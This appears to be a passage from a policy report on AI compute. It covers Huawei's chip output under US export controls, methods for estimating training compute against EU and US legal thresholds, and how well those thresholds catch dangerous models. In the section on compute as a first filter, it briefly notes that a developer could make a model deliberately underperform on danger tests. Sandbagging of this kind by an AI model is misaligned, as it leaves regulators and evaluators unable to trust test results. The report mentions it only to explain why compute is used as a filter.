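Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million. The average Nvidia chip is more than six times as fast. Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute. Using the high end of Epoch AI's interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises the figure to only 6%.

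Memory is the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI builds its estimate from Huawei's likely sources of it:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six will contain Chinese HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before the restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. The hoarding suggests that the companies expected the controls to hurt them. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about one million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's expected output.

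The estimate for smuggled memory is little more than a guess. Epoch AI assumes that unusually high revenue at two distributors came from illegal sales, then converts that revenue into memory at $15 a gigabyte. But this memory goes into only about 230,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Removing those chips would lower Huawei's total, and even doubling its output would leave it below 8% of Nvidia's.

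Limits on factory equipment have probably done less to restrict how many chips Huawei makes now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, would have enough capacity to produce millions of them. The limits do affect the quality of the chips, because SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

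Huawei's gap with Nvidia is stronger evidence that the controls have had an effect than the lag in Chinese models is, because Huawei lacks specific products that the United States restricts. The size of the gap does not measure that effect, however. Chinese memory and processor manufacturing already trailed the leaders before 2022, so only part of the gap can be due to the controls.

### Why the effect is so hard to isolate

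Analysts can only compare China before and after 2022, and too much else changed in that time to isolate the effect of the export controls. Stockpiles delayed the effect of each new rule, so a control could look useless for a year and then begin to restrict supply. Smuggled and rented chips gave developers more compute than the rules were meant to allow, while Beijing's own limits on chip purchases reduced China's compute.

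Developers also learned to train capable models with less compute. DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier. R1 scored 139 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. xAI's Grok 3, released a month after R1, also scored 139 but took almost 90 times as much training compute. R1 makes up for some of the difference by using extra compute to reason at length before it answers. Even so, these figures show that it is risky to infer a model's quality from its training compute.

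Some Chinese models may also be capable partly because their developers trained them on the outputs of stronger American models, a practice called distillation. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. A developer that relies on distillation can stay a few months behind the leaders with much less compute than it would need to reach the same level alone, so its lag would partly measure how quickly it can copy them.

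An invented example shows how much these complications matter. Suppose a model's capability depends on its effective compute, meaning the FLOP used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The best American developer has 100 units of compute and an efficiency of 1, and its effective compute grows tenfold each year. A Chinese developer has 10 units and an efficiency of 2, which gives it 20 units of effective compute, a fifth of the American total. Its lag is

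12 × log₁₀(100 ÷ 20) = 8.4 months

Everyone can observe this lag. The effect of the controls depends on what the Chinese developer would have had without them:

| Without controls | Compute | Efficiency | Lag without controls | Effect of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It buys four times as many chips | 40 | 2 | 1.2 months | 7.2 months |
| Beijing blocks the extra chips | 10 | 2 | 8.4 months | None |
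| It buys twice as many chips but works less on efficiency | 20 | 1 | 8.4 months | None |

The controls account for almost the entire lag in the first case and none of it in the other two. More accurate benchmarks would measure the 8.4-month lag more precisely but could not show which case is correct.

### Do the controls bind, or do they spur substitution?

Supporters of the controls mostly point to hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and concluded that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. It also noted that Huawei's next chip would be weaker than the one it replaced. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because Huawei had obtained many of its earlier processors from TSMC and had to switch to smaller ones that SMIC could make more reliably.

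Critics reply that the controls created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips in China, has long made this argument. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). These customers also expose faults in Huawei's software, and Epoch AI agrees that this could help Huawei improve it faster.

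Huawei's revenue can grow by 60% while it falls further behind Nvidia, and a larger share of the Chinese market is worth less if Chinese customers cannot get enough chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would continue to prefer Western chips for training whenever they could get them. Strong demand for H200s in mainland China is consistent with that prediction.

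The critics have a stronger case on models. If the shortage of compute were crippling, the lag should have grown as American companies built larger data centres, but there is no clear sign of that through mid-2026. Bloomberg Intelligence described Chinese developers as taking an approach that uses less compute. Supporters can answer that American developers may adopt the same methods and still have more chips. They can also argue that smuggling, rented compute and distillation have kept the lag artificially short, and that better enforcement would lengthen it.

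Critics also object to comparing chips by rated speed. Huawei connects far more chips into a single system than Nvidia does. Epoch AI also calculates that, for work limited by memory bandwidth, Huawei's best 2026 chip may offer as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's B300. That would help Chinese companies serve users, but it does not increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

The two sides disagree about what will happen to Huawei's chip production once the stockpile of foreign memory is gone. If the controls are constraining Huawei, its production of chips with HBM should depend closely on Chinese memory output and smuggling. If substitution is working, Chinese memory makers should fill the gap faster than Epoch AI expects. Production figures for 2027 and 2028 will therefore be more informative than those for 2026, when Huawei could still use the stockpile.

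### What trade data can reveal

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses a comparison to estimate how export controls affected trade in chips and chipmaking equipment. It uses data on monthly exports in 32 product categories from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It examines the rules of October 2022, those of October 2023, which took effect that November, and two narrower measures from June 2020 and August 2022.

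The method is called a triple difference because it compares exports before and after a rule, to China and to other countries, and of restricted and unrestricted products. Suppose American exports of restricted products to China fall by 40%, exports of unrestricted products to China fall by 20%, and exports to other countries don't change. The 20% fall reflects a general decline in trade with China, which would have left exports of restricted products at 80% of their old level. They are at 60% instead, so the estimated effect of the rule is a 25% fall, from 80% to 60% of the old level.

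Bonnet and colleagues found that the controls reduced American chip exports to China by about 21% in their preferred estimate, which is only weakly significant, and by 36% in another. They found no significant change in American equipment exports, but equipment exports to China from the other economies rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan, while Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment fell.

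Chinese companies appear to have bought more equipment from suppliers outside the United States, partly because they feared that the Dutch and Japanese governments would soon impose their own restrictions. The researchers call this increase an unintended effect of the export controls. It became large after about eight months and then persisted.

The method assumes that without the controls, exports of restricted products to China would have followed the same path as the comparison groups. Bonnet and colleagues supported this assumption by checking that the trends were similar before the controls. But if Beijing's industrial policy raised demand specifically for the restricted machines at the same time, the method would count that demand as an effect of the controls. A stricter comparison that accounts for some of these shifts lowers the equipment estimate from 66% to about 37%.

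Diversion can also make the estimated fall in exports to China larger than the true one. If a chip bound for China goes to Malaysia first, recorded exports to China fall and those to Malaysia, one of the comparison countries, rise. Bonnet and colleagues made only a preliminary check for re-routing through Southeast Asia.

The results are weak evidence about AI in particular because the product categories mix AI chips with many ordinary ones, so an almost complete ban on the most advanced chips could appear as a moderate fall in the total. Bonnet and colleagues also found that China's share of the world's output of chips of all kinds rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023, probably because factories planned years earlier had opened. They write that researchers would need data on output by level of technology and on the performance of individual companies to determine whether the controls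 had held back advanced production. The study also ends before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, a measure the paper wrongly dates to 2023.

Bonnet and colleagues cite two studies of individual companies that add to the evidence that controls can harm the country that imposes them. In one, Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers became less profitable after the United States restricted their Chinese customers. The other found that targeted Chinese companies that had relied on American imports became more innovative. Neither result measures the effect on AI models.

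### Which records would narrow the question?

A record of how much compute each Chinese developer could use each month, including smuggled and rented chips, would help establish whether a lack of compute held it back. If developers started larger training runs as soon as new chips arrived, they had probably been short of chips. If the chips sat idle, something else, such as software, electricity or money, was the constraint.

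Training records would help explain the lag. For each major model, researchers would need to know the FLOP used, the type and location of the chips, and how much of the training data came from other models. They could then estimate how much of a model's progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms or distillation.

Researchers could use licence decisions to compare similar Chinese companies that received chips at different times. The US government has approved H200 sales to some Chinese companies, and Beijing has let only some of those companies import the chips. Suppose the companies that received chips early improved their models by ten points on a benchmark over the next year, while similar companies that had to wait improved by six. Early access might then explain about four points of the improvement. Researchers would need the dates, quantities and refusals from both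 governments.

Even this comparison would be imperfect. If Beijing favours its strongest developers, they might have improved faster even without the chips. Companies that receive chips can also rent them to those that do not, which would make the chips' effect look smaller than it is.

Comparisons between Chinese companies also miss effects that all of them share. If the controls led Beijing to spend more on chip factories, every developer in China may eventually benefit, including those that received no H200s. If the shortage led DeepSeek to find more efficient methods and publish them, its competitors in China and the United States could use them too.

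To estimate the effect on China as a whole, analysts have to assume what Beijing, Nvidia and Chinese developers would have done if the United States had never imposed export controls. Even complete records would not settle whether Beijing would have let Chinese companies depend on Nvidia.

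## Which AI models exceed the legal training-compute thresholds?

Public estimates put 33 AI models above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and three above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's and New York's laws. The true numbers are almost certainly higher, because the count of 33 dates from mid-2025 and the leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used. Even with full disclosure, it may be unclear whether a model close to a threshold exceeds it, because the total depends on which computation the law counts.

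### What the thresholds trigger

| Law | Threshold | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework (large developers), report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
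| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

The New York duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law then treats it as a model with systemic risk. According to the law firm CMS (2026), a package of amendments in 2026 left the main duties for general-purpose models generally unchanged.

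Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), developers should estimate a model's compute before the main training run begins, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. Once a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe the estimation method.

The set of models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold differs from the set with legal duties today. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced despite its compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The Act also covers only models on the EU market, and developers whose models were there before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

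### Estimating compute from the model

If a developer publishes a language model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six FLOP per parameter for each token.

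DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

The word "active" matters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's next major model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). An outsider who used the larger number would overestimate the model's training compute 33-fold and place it above every threshold in the table.

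The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. This usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more.

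### Estimating compute from the chips

The other standard method multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the running time and the utilisation. It requires no knowledge of the model's design, but small uncertainties in the inputs combine into a large one in the estimate.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. If they had run for 68 days at 40% utilisation, they would have performed 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the result of the first method. An outsider who knew the number of chips but not the training time or utilisation could use the usual ranges for modern training runs, which Erben and colleagues put at two to four months and 20–60%. Those ranges give between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the outsider could be confident that the model exceeded the EU threshold but could not quite rule out that it also reached California's.

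Numerical precision adds to the uncertainty. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the compute estimate depends on which precision the developer used. The EU guidelines count operations of any precision equally.

When a developer discloses enough to apply both methods, the results differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, based on 23 pairs of estimates in the Joint Research Centre study. The study recommends that developers report both results and that regulators use their geometric mean. The Commission instead lets developers choose either method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a model with a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be on either side of the EU threshold.

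### When the developer publishes neither

For most leading closed models, outsiders lack the inputs for either method, so Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models with known compute, then uses the curve to infer a new model's compute from its score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested how well benchmark scores predict training compute, using models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. A regulator who relied on the estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

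The method also fails for models that reason at length before answering, because their scores partly reflect the compute they use while answering. As training methods improve, newer models need less training compute to reach the same score, so the method overestimates how much they used.

Researchers can also estimate training compute from developers' remarks about cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which runs from just above the EU threshold to California's threshold.

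Sometimes the only evidence that a model exceeds a threshold is that it performs well and its developer has plenty of chips. Such evidence can mislead, because a company's newest model is not always its largest. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising. OpenAI could probably gain more from improving an existing model than from a larger initial run.

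Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives each training-compute estimate a confidence label. "Confident" means that the true figure is probably within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. The range for a "likely" estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶, so the model could be below both thresholds, between them or above both. Even an error of a factor of 30 would not change the legal status of a model far from any threshold, such as one at 10²¹ FLOP.

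### What counts as training compute

Developers first train a modern model on a huge body of text (pre-training), then refine it with selected examples (fine-tuning) and with rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). Both EU and Californian law add up the compute from all of these stages. The EU rules also include some of the compute used to produce the training data.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities:

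| Counts towards the EU threshold | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training the "parent" model that the new one learns to imitate |
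| | Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |

Discarded samples can add a lot to the compute total. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and its developer trains it on the best ten. Generating text takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token and training takes about six, so generating the 100 answers takes 200 units of compute and training on the ten takes 60. Counting only the training would miss more than three quarters of the total.

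AlphaGo Zero, an older DeepMind system, is an extreme example. It learned to play the board game Go by playing against itself, and almost all of the compute went into producing the data. Erben and colleagues calculate that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from it took about 10¹¹.

The exemption for parent models, by contrast, lowers the compute that counts toward the threshold. If a developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a large model and then 5 × 10²⁴ on a small one that imitates it (distillation), the small model stays below the EU threshold. The developer has to add the compute that the large model used to write private training examples, but not the compute used to train the large model.

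The compute a company uses to update its own model counts towards that model's total, so a model can cross the threshold long after its release. If another company modifies the model, that company generally becomes responsible for the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

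Erben and colleagues instead recommend excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, although they acknowledge that the Act's preamble mentions synthetic data. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the total compute.

The largest disagreement is over how to count the compute used for combined models. If a developer builds one model out of ten that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, or 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total would be 10²⁶ FLOP, the sum of all ten. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, but they saw no evidence that anyone had done so.

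### One model on both sides of the line

DeepSeek pre-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the EU threshold, so the details of the calculation could determine whether the model exceeds it.

DeepSeek then trained separate specialist versions for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and finally trained a single model to imitate all of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the specialists took 10% as much compute as pre-training and the final stage took 1%:

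| What the rule counts | Total | EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Below |
| Pre-training and the final stage | 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Below |
| Pre-training, the specialists and the final stage | 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above |

Under the 20% rule that Erben and colleagues propose, DeepSeek could count only the compute in the first row. The second row seems closest to the Commission's guidelines, because the specialists are parent models of the final model and the guidelines exempt the training of parent models. But the guidelines also treat everything a developer does after pre-training as part of the same model's development, which would be an argument for the third row.

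The choice of formula could also determine whether V4 exceeds the threshold. If a detailed calculation raised the estimate by 7%, as it did for Llama 3.1, pre-training alone would come to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The increase may be smaller for V4, because DeepSeek redesigned it to need less computation for long texts.

None of these choices would change what the model can do. A regulator who uses a sharp threshold has to expect cases like this one, whether or not training compute is a good guide to danger.

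### How many models are above the thresholds?

The 33 models that Epoch AI estimated to be at or above 10²⁵ FLOP include GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and several versions of Claude and Gemini. Epoch AI considered only nine of the estimates precise. For eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no figure and inferred from their performance and their developers' resources that they were above the threshold. It could not rule out another 22 models, so the total in mid-2025 could have been as high as 55, or higher if Epoch AI had overlooked any.

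The list contains only two models with estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI's Grok 3 used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is speculative, and Epoch AI thought the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵. The third model known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP is Grok 4, from July 2025. Its training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is the largest known, according to Epoch AI.

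Two forecasts from spring 2025 predicted much larger numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. "Notable" models are those that are widely used, highly cited, expensive to train or otherwise significant.

The projection extends past trends. It assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, that the number of notable models grows by 18% a year, and that the number within a factor of ten of the largest grows by 11%. The result for 2030 depends heavily on investment and on how many companies can keep up:

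| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 |

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the total compute available for training and divided it among models of different sizes based on past patterns. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with a median of 81. If Epoch AI's median path grows at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it reaches about 120 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. But both forecasts extrapolate from much the same history, so they could easily share the same errors.

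A count from mid-2025 is too early to test Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. They started from about 30 models in April 2025, and steady growth towards their median would give roughly 60 by December 2026.

Three models are known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, far fewer than the 30 that Epoch AI projected for the start of 2027 or the 10 in its conservative scenario. Developers may have trained fewer very large models than expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that the big companies were spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods before committing to huge runs, an account consistent with GPT-5.

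But the shortfall may also reflect secrecy. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest run of late 2026 would use almost ten times as much compute as Grok 4's. If a developer has carried out such a run without publishing its chips, data or costs, outsiders may be unable to estimate its compute well enough to list the model. Public data cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from each cause.

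The Joint Research Centre study's projections of the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which shows how uncertain any estimate was. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of models covered more stable. Kumar and Manning estimated that a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer could not be sure of its obligations without knowing how much compute its largest competitor had used.

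### The EU's list of models

The EU ought to have a better count than outsiders. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one.

The Commission did not have firm numbers before the notification duty began. In 2025, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the legal news service Out-Law that "large numbers of models are likely" to have exceeded the compute threshold.

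A published list of the models that the Commission treats as systemic risks would differ from a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would leave out models whose developers successfully contested the classification and include any below that level that the Commission designated. It could also omit older models until August 2027. Article 52 does not require the list to state each model's compute.

### The figures that developers hold

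To apply the thresholds reliably, outsiders would need each developer's own compute total for each model, broken down into pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and any merged models. They could then recalculate the total under a different counting rule. Developers already have most of this information, and for models that cross the EU threshold, they must send the Commission a total and explain how they calculated it.

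Public lists and both forecasts leave out models that a company uses only internally and that nobody outside it has heard of. California's definition depends on training compute, whether or not the developer releases the model. The EU's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market. The guidelines extend this to internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights. A company that uses a model solely to help its own researchers could argue that neither condition applies and that it does not have to give the Commission a compute figure.

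## Do training-compute thresholds catch the riskiest models?

The most capable AI models are usually among those trained with the most compute, so training-compute thresholds probably catch most of them. Nobody knows what share of dangerous models the thresholds catch, because testers rarely examine models below them. There are signs that the thresholds miss some. In 2026, an open model that may fall just short of the EU threshold did about as well on a set of hacking tasks as a leading closed model from five months earlier.

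### Recall and precision

The question becomes testable once someone chooses a measure of danger, such as a minimum score on a test of hacking ability. Every model is then either dangerous or not by that measure, and either above or below the threshold. Two ratios describe how well the threshold works:

recall = dangerous models above the threshold ÷ all dangerous models

precision = dangerous models above the threshold ÷ all models above the threshold

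Lowering a threshold cannot reduce recall, because the rule still covers every model it covered before, but it usually reduces precision. For example, a threshold of zero would cover every model, dangerous or harmless.

For a rule that only selects models for a closer look, missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than flagging a harmless one. A dangerous model below the threshold may reach the public without anyone having to test it. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some tests and paperwork, but can contest the classification under EU law. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, states that thresholds work only if the models that developers can train below them remain non-dangerous.

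### Dangerous by which measure?

Some researchers judge a model's risk by what it can do without safeguards, while others also consider its safeguards, such as how reliably it refuses harmful requests. This choice can change which models look riskiest. Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers, reported in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* that the most capable models were mostly closed. Yet OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low on its risk index. A threshold that caught mainly GPT and Claude models could therefore have high precision when danger is measured by capability but low precision when Concordia's index is used.

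Developers also set their own definitions of danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI for having only an internal group approve the harm scenarios behind its danger thresholds. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common testing framework, describes existing danger tests as specific to one company, limited to one capability or impossible to combine into a single profile.

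Records of actual harm would not resolve the disagreement. Lawmakers designed the thresholds mainly to guard against rare disasters, and there are too few of those to draw conclusions from. Harm also depends on who uses a model and how well the targets defend themselves. A model with no known victims may be harmless, or no capable criminal may have tried it yet.

### What selective testing hides

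Models that already look powerful get the most thorough tests. By the time of its first public report on trends, AISI had evaluated more than 30 state-of-the-art models and shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. The laws reinforce this pattern because they generally require risk assessments only for models that reach the compute threshold.

Suppose there are 100 models and a threshold flags 12 of them. Tests find that 8 of the 12 are dangerous, so precision is 67%. Recall, the share of all dangerous models that the threshold flags, depends on the other 88, which nobody has tested. It is 100% if none of them is dangerous and 10% if 72 of them are. Better tests of the 12 flagged models could not distinguish between these cases.

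Suppose researchers test a random 11 of the 88 models below the threshold and find one dangerous model. At that rate, about eight of the 88 would be dangerous, so the threshold would have caught 8 of 16, a recall of about 50%. Because the sample is tiny, the result is compatible with anywhere from 1 to 30 dangerous models below the threshold, which gives a 90% interval for recall of 21% to 89%. Testing 44 models and finding four dangerous ones would give the same central estimate but narrow the interval to 36–67%.

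The calculation works only if researchers choose the models at random. If they picked the 11 with the best benchmark scores and found one dangerous model, they could infer little about the other 77, which are probably weaker. Published tests of smaller models often focus on the most impressive ones. Such tests can prove that a threshold misses some dangerous models, but not how many.

### Compute as a first filter

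Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, call compute both the most suitable metric for deciding which general-purpose models deserve scrutiny and "a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that more compute lowers a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors), that lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, and that greater abilities make misuse or failure more harmful.

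Each of the three links between compute and risk is imperfect, and the errors compound. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5. Compute would then account for about a quarter of the variation in risk.

The practical advantages of compute thresholds are stronger. Developers know roughly how much compute a model will need before they start training, but they can test its abilities only during or after training. A cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. A developer could deliberately make a model do badly on a test without reducing its abilities, but cutting training compute without improving its methods would make the model worse. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run would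 cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶, so thresholds spare most small companies.

They therefore want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. Models above the line would undergo tests, and the results would determine which safety measures the developer must take. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which does a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a filter, every new model would need expensive danger tests. Large companies could afford them but many startups could not, and most of the models tested would be very unlikely to be dangerous.

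### The case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published an influential essay against compute thresholds in 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument for policymakers. Cleaner data, better fine-tuning and new model designs can improve a model without extra compute. A model's risk also depends on its training data, its safety training and where people use it. Cohere likens compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage, without asking whether the power feeds a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

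Cohere also points to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B. The numbers in these names are parameter counts in billions. Parameter count is a poor guide to compute because the amount of training text matters just as much. According to figures in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Llama 3 8B used more than half as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, which has nine times as many parameters. Cohere's examples therefore show that parameter count is a bad measure of ability, but they make compute look like a worse measure than it is.

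The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Cohere accepts that compute thresholds have some merit, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute alone should not determine which safety measures a model needs. They also argue that Hooker misrepresents existing laws, which use thresholds mostly to trigger reports and tests.

This response deals well with false alarms, because the tests can clear a harmless model, but it does not help with risky models below the threshold, which are never tested. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they expect other regulation to cover part of that gap.

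Cohere suggests replacing fixed thresholds with moving ones, for example by scrutinising the models that score best on regularly updated benchmarks. This might well improve recall, but someone would first have to run the benchmarks on every model, which is the work Transformer wants to avoid.

### How well compute predicts general ability

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tests the first part of the argument on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to estimate how much of the difference between models came from compute, release date, developer and everything else.

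Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, but it accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best-scoring ones. Ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%.

These results support Heim and Koessler's view for frontier models and Hooker's for models below the frontier. Even after accounting for the developer and the date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10²⁶. The tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and California's is small by comparison. Some of this spread may come from errors in the compute estimates or from training aimed at the benchmark, so the true differences in efficiency could be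 smaller.

Mertens and colleagues also found that progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell at the same rate, and the first model to have it needed 10²⁶ FLOP, a model trained one such period later would need 1.3 × 10²⁵. After a second period it would need 1.8 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore catch a smaller share of the riskiest models over time, even if no developer tries to evade it.

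Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then cover more small developers. Heim and Koessler add that a given ability may become less dangerous as society learns to defend against it, in which case the threshold would not need to fall as quickly.

### Three problems with counting FLOP

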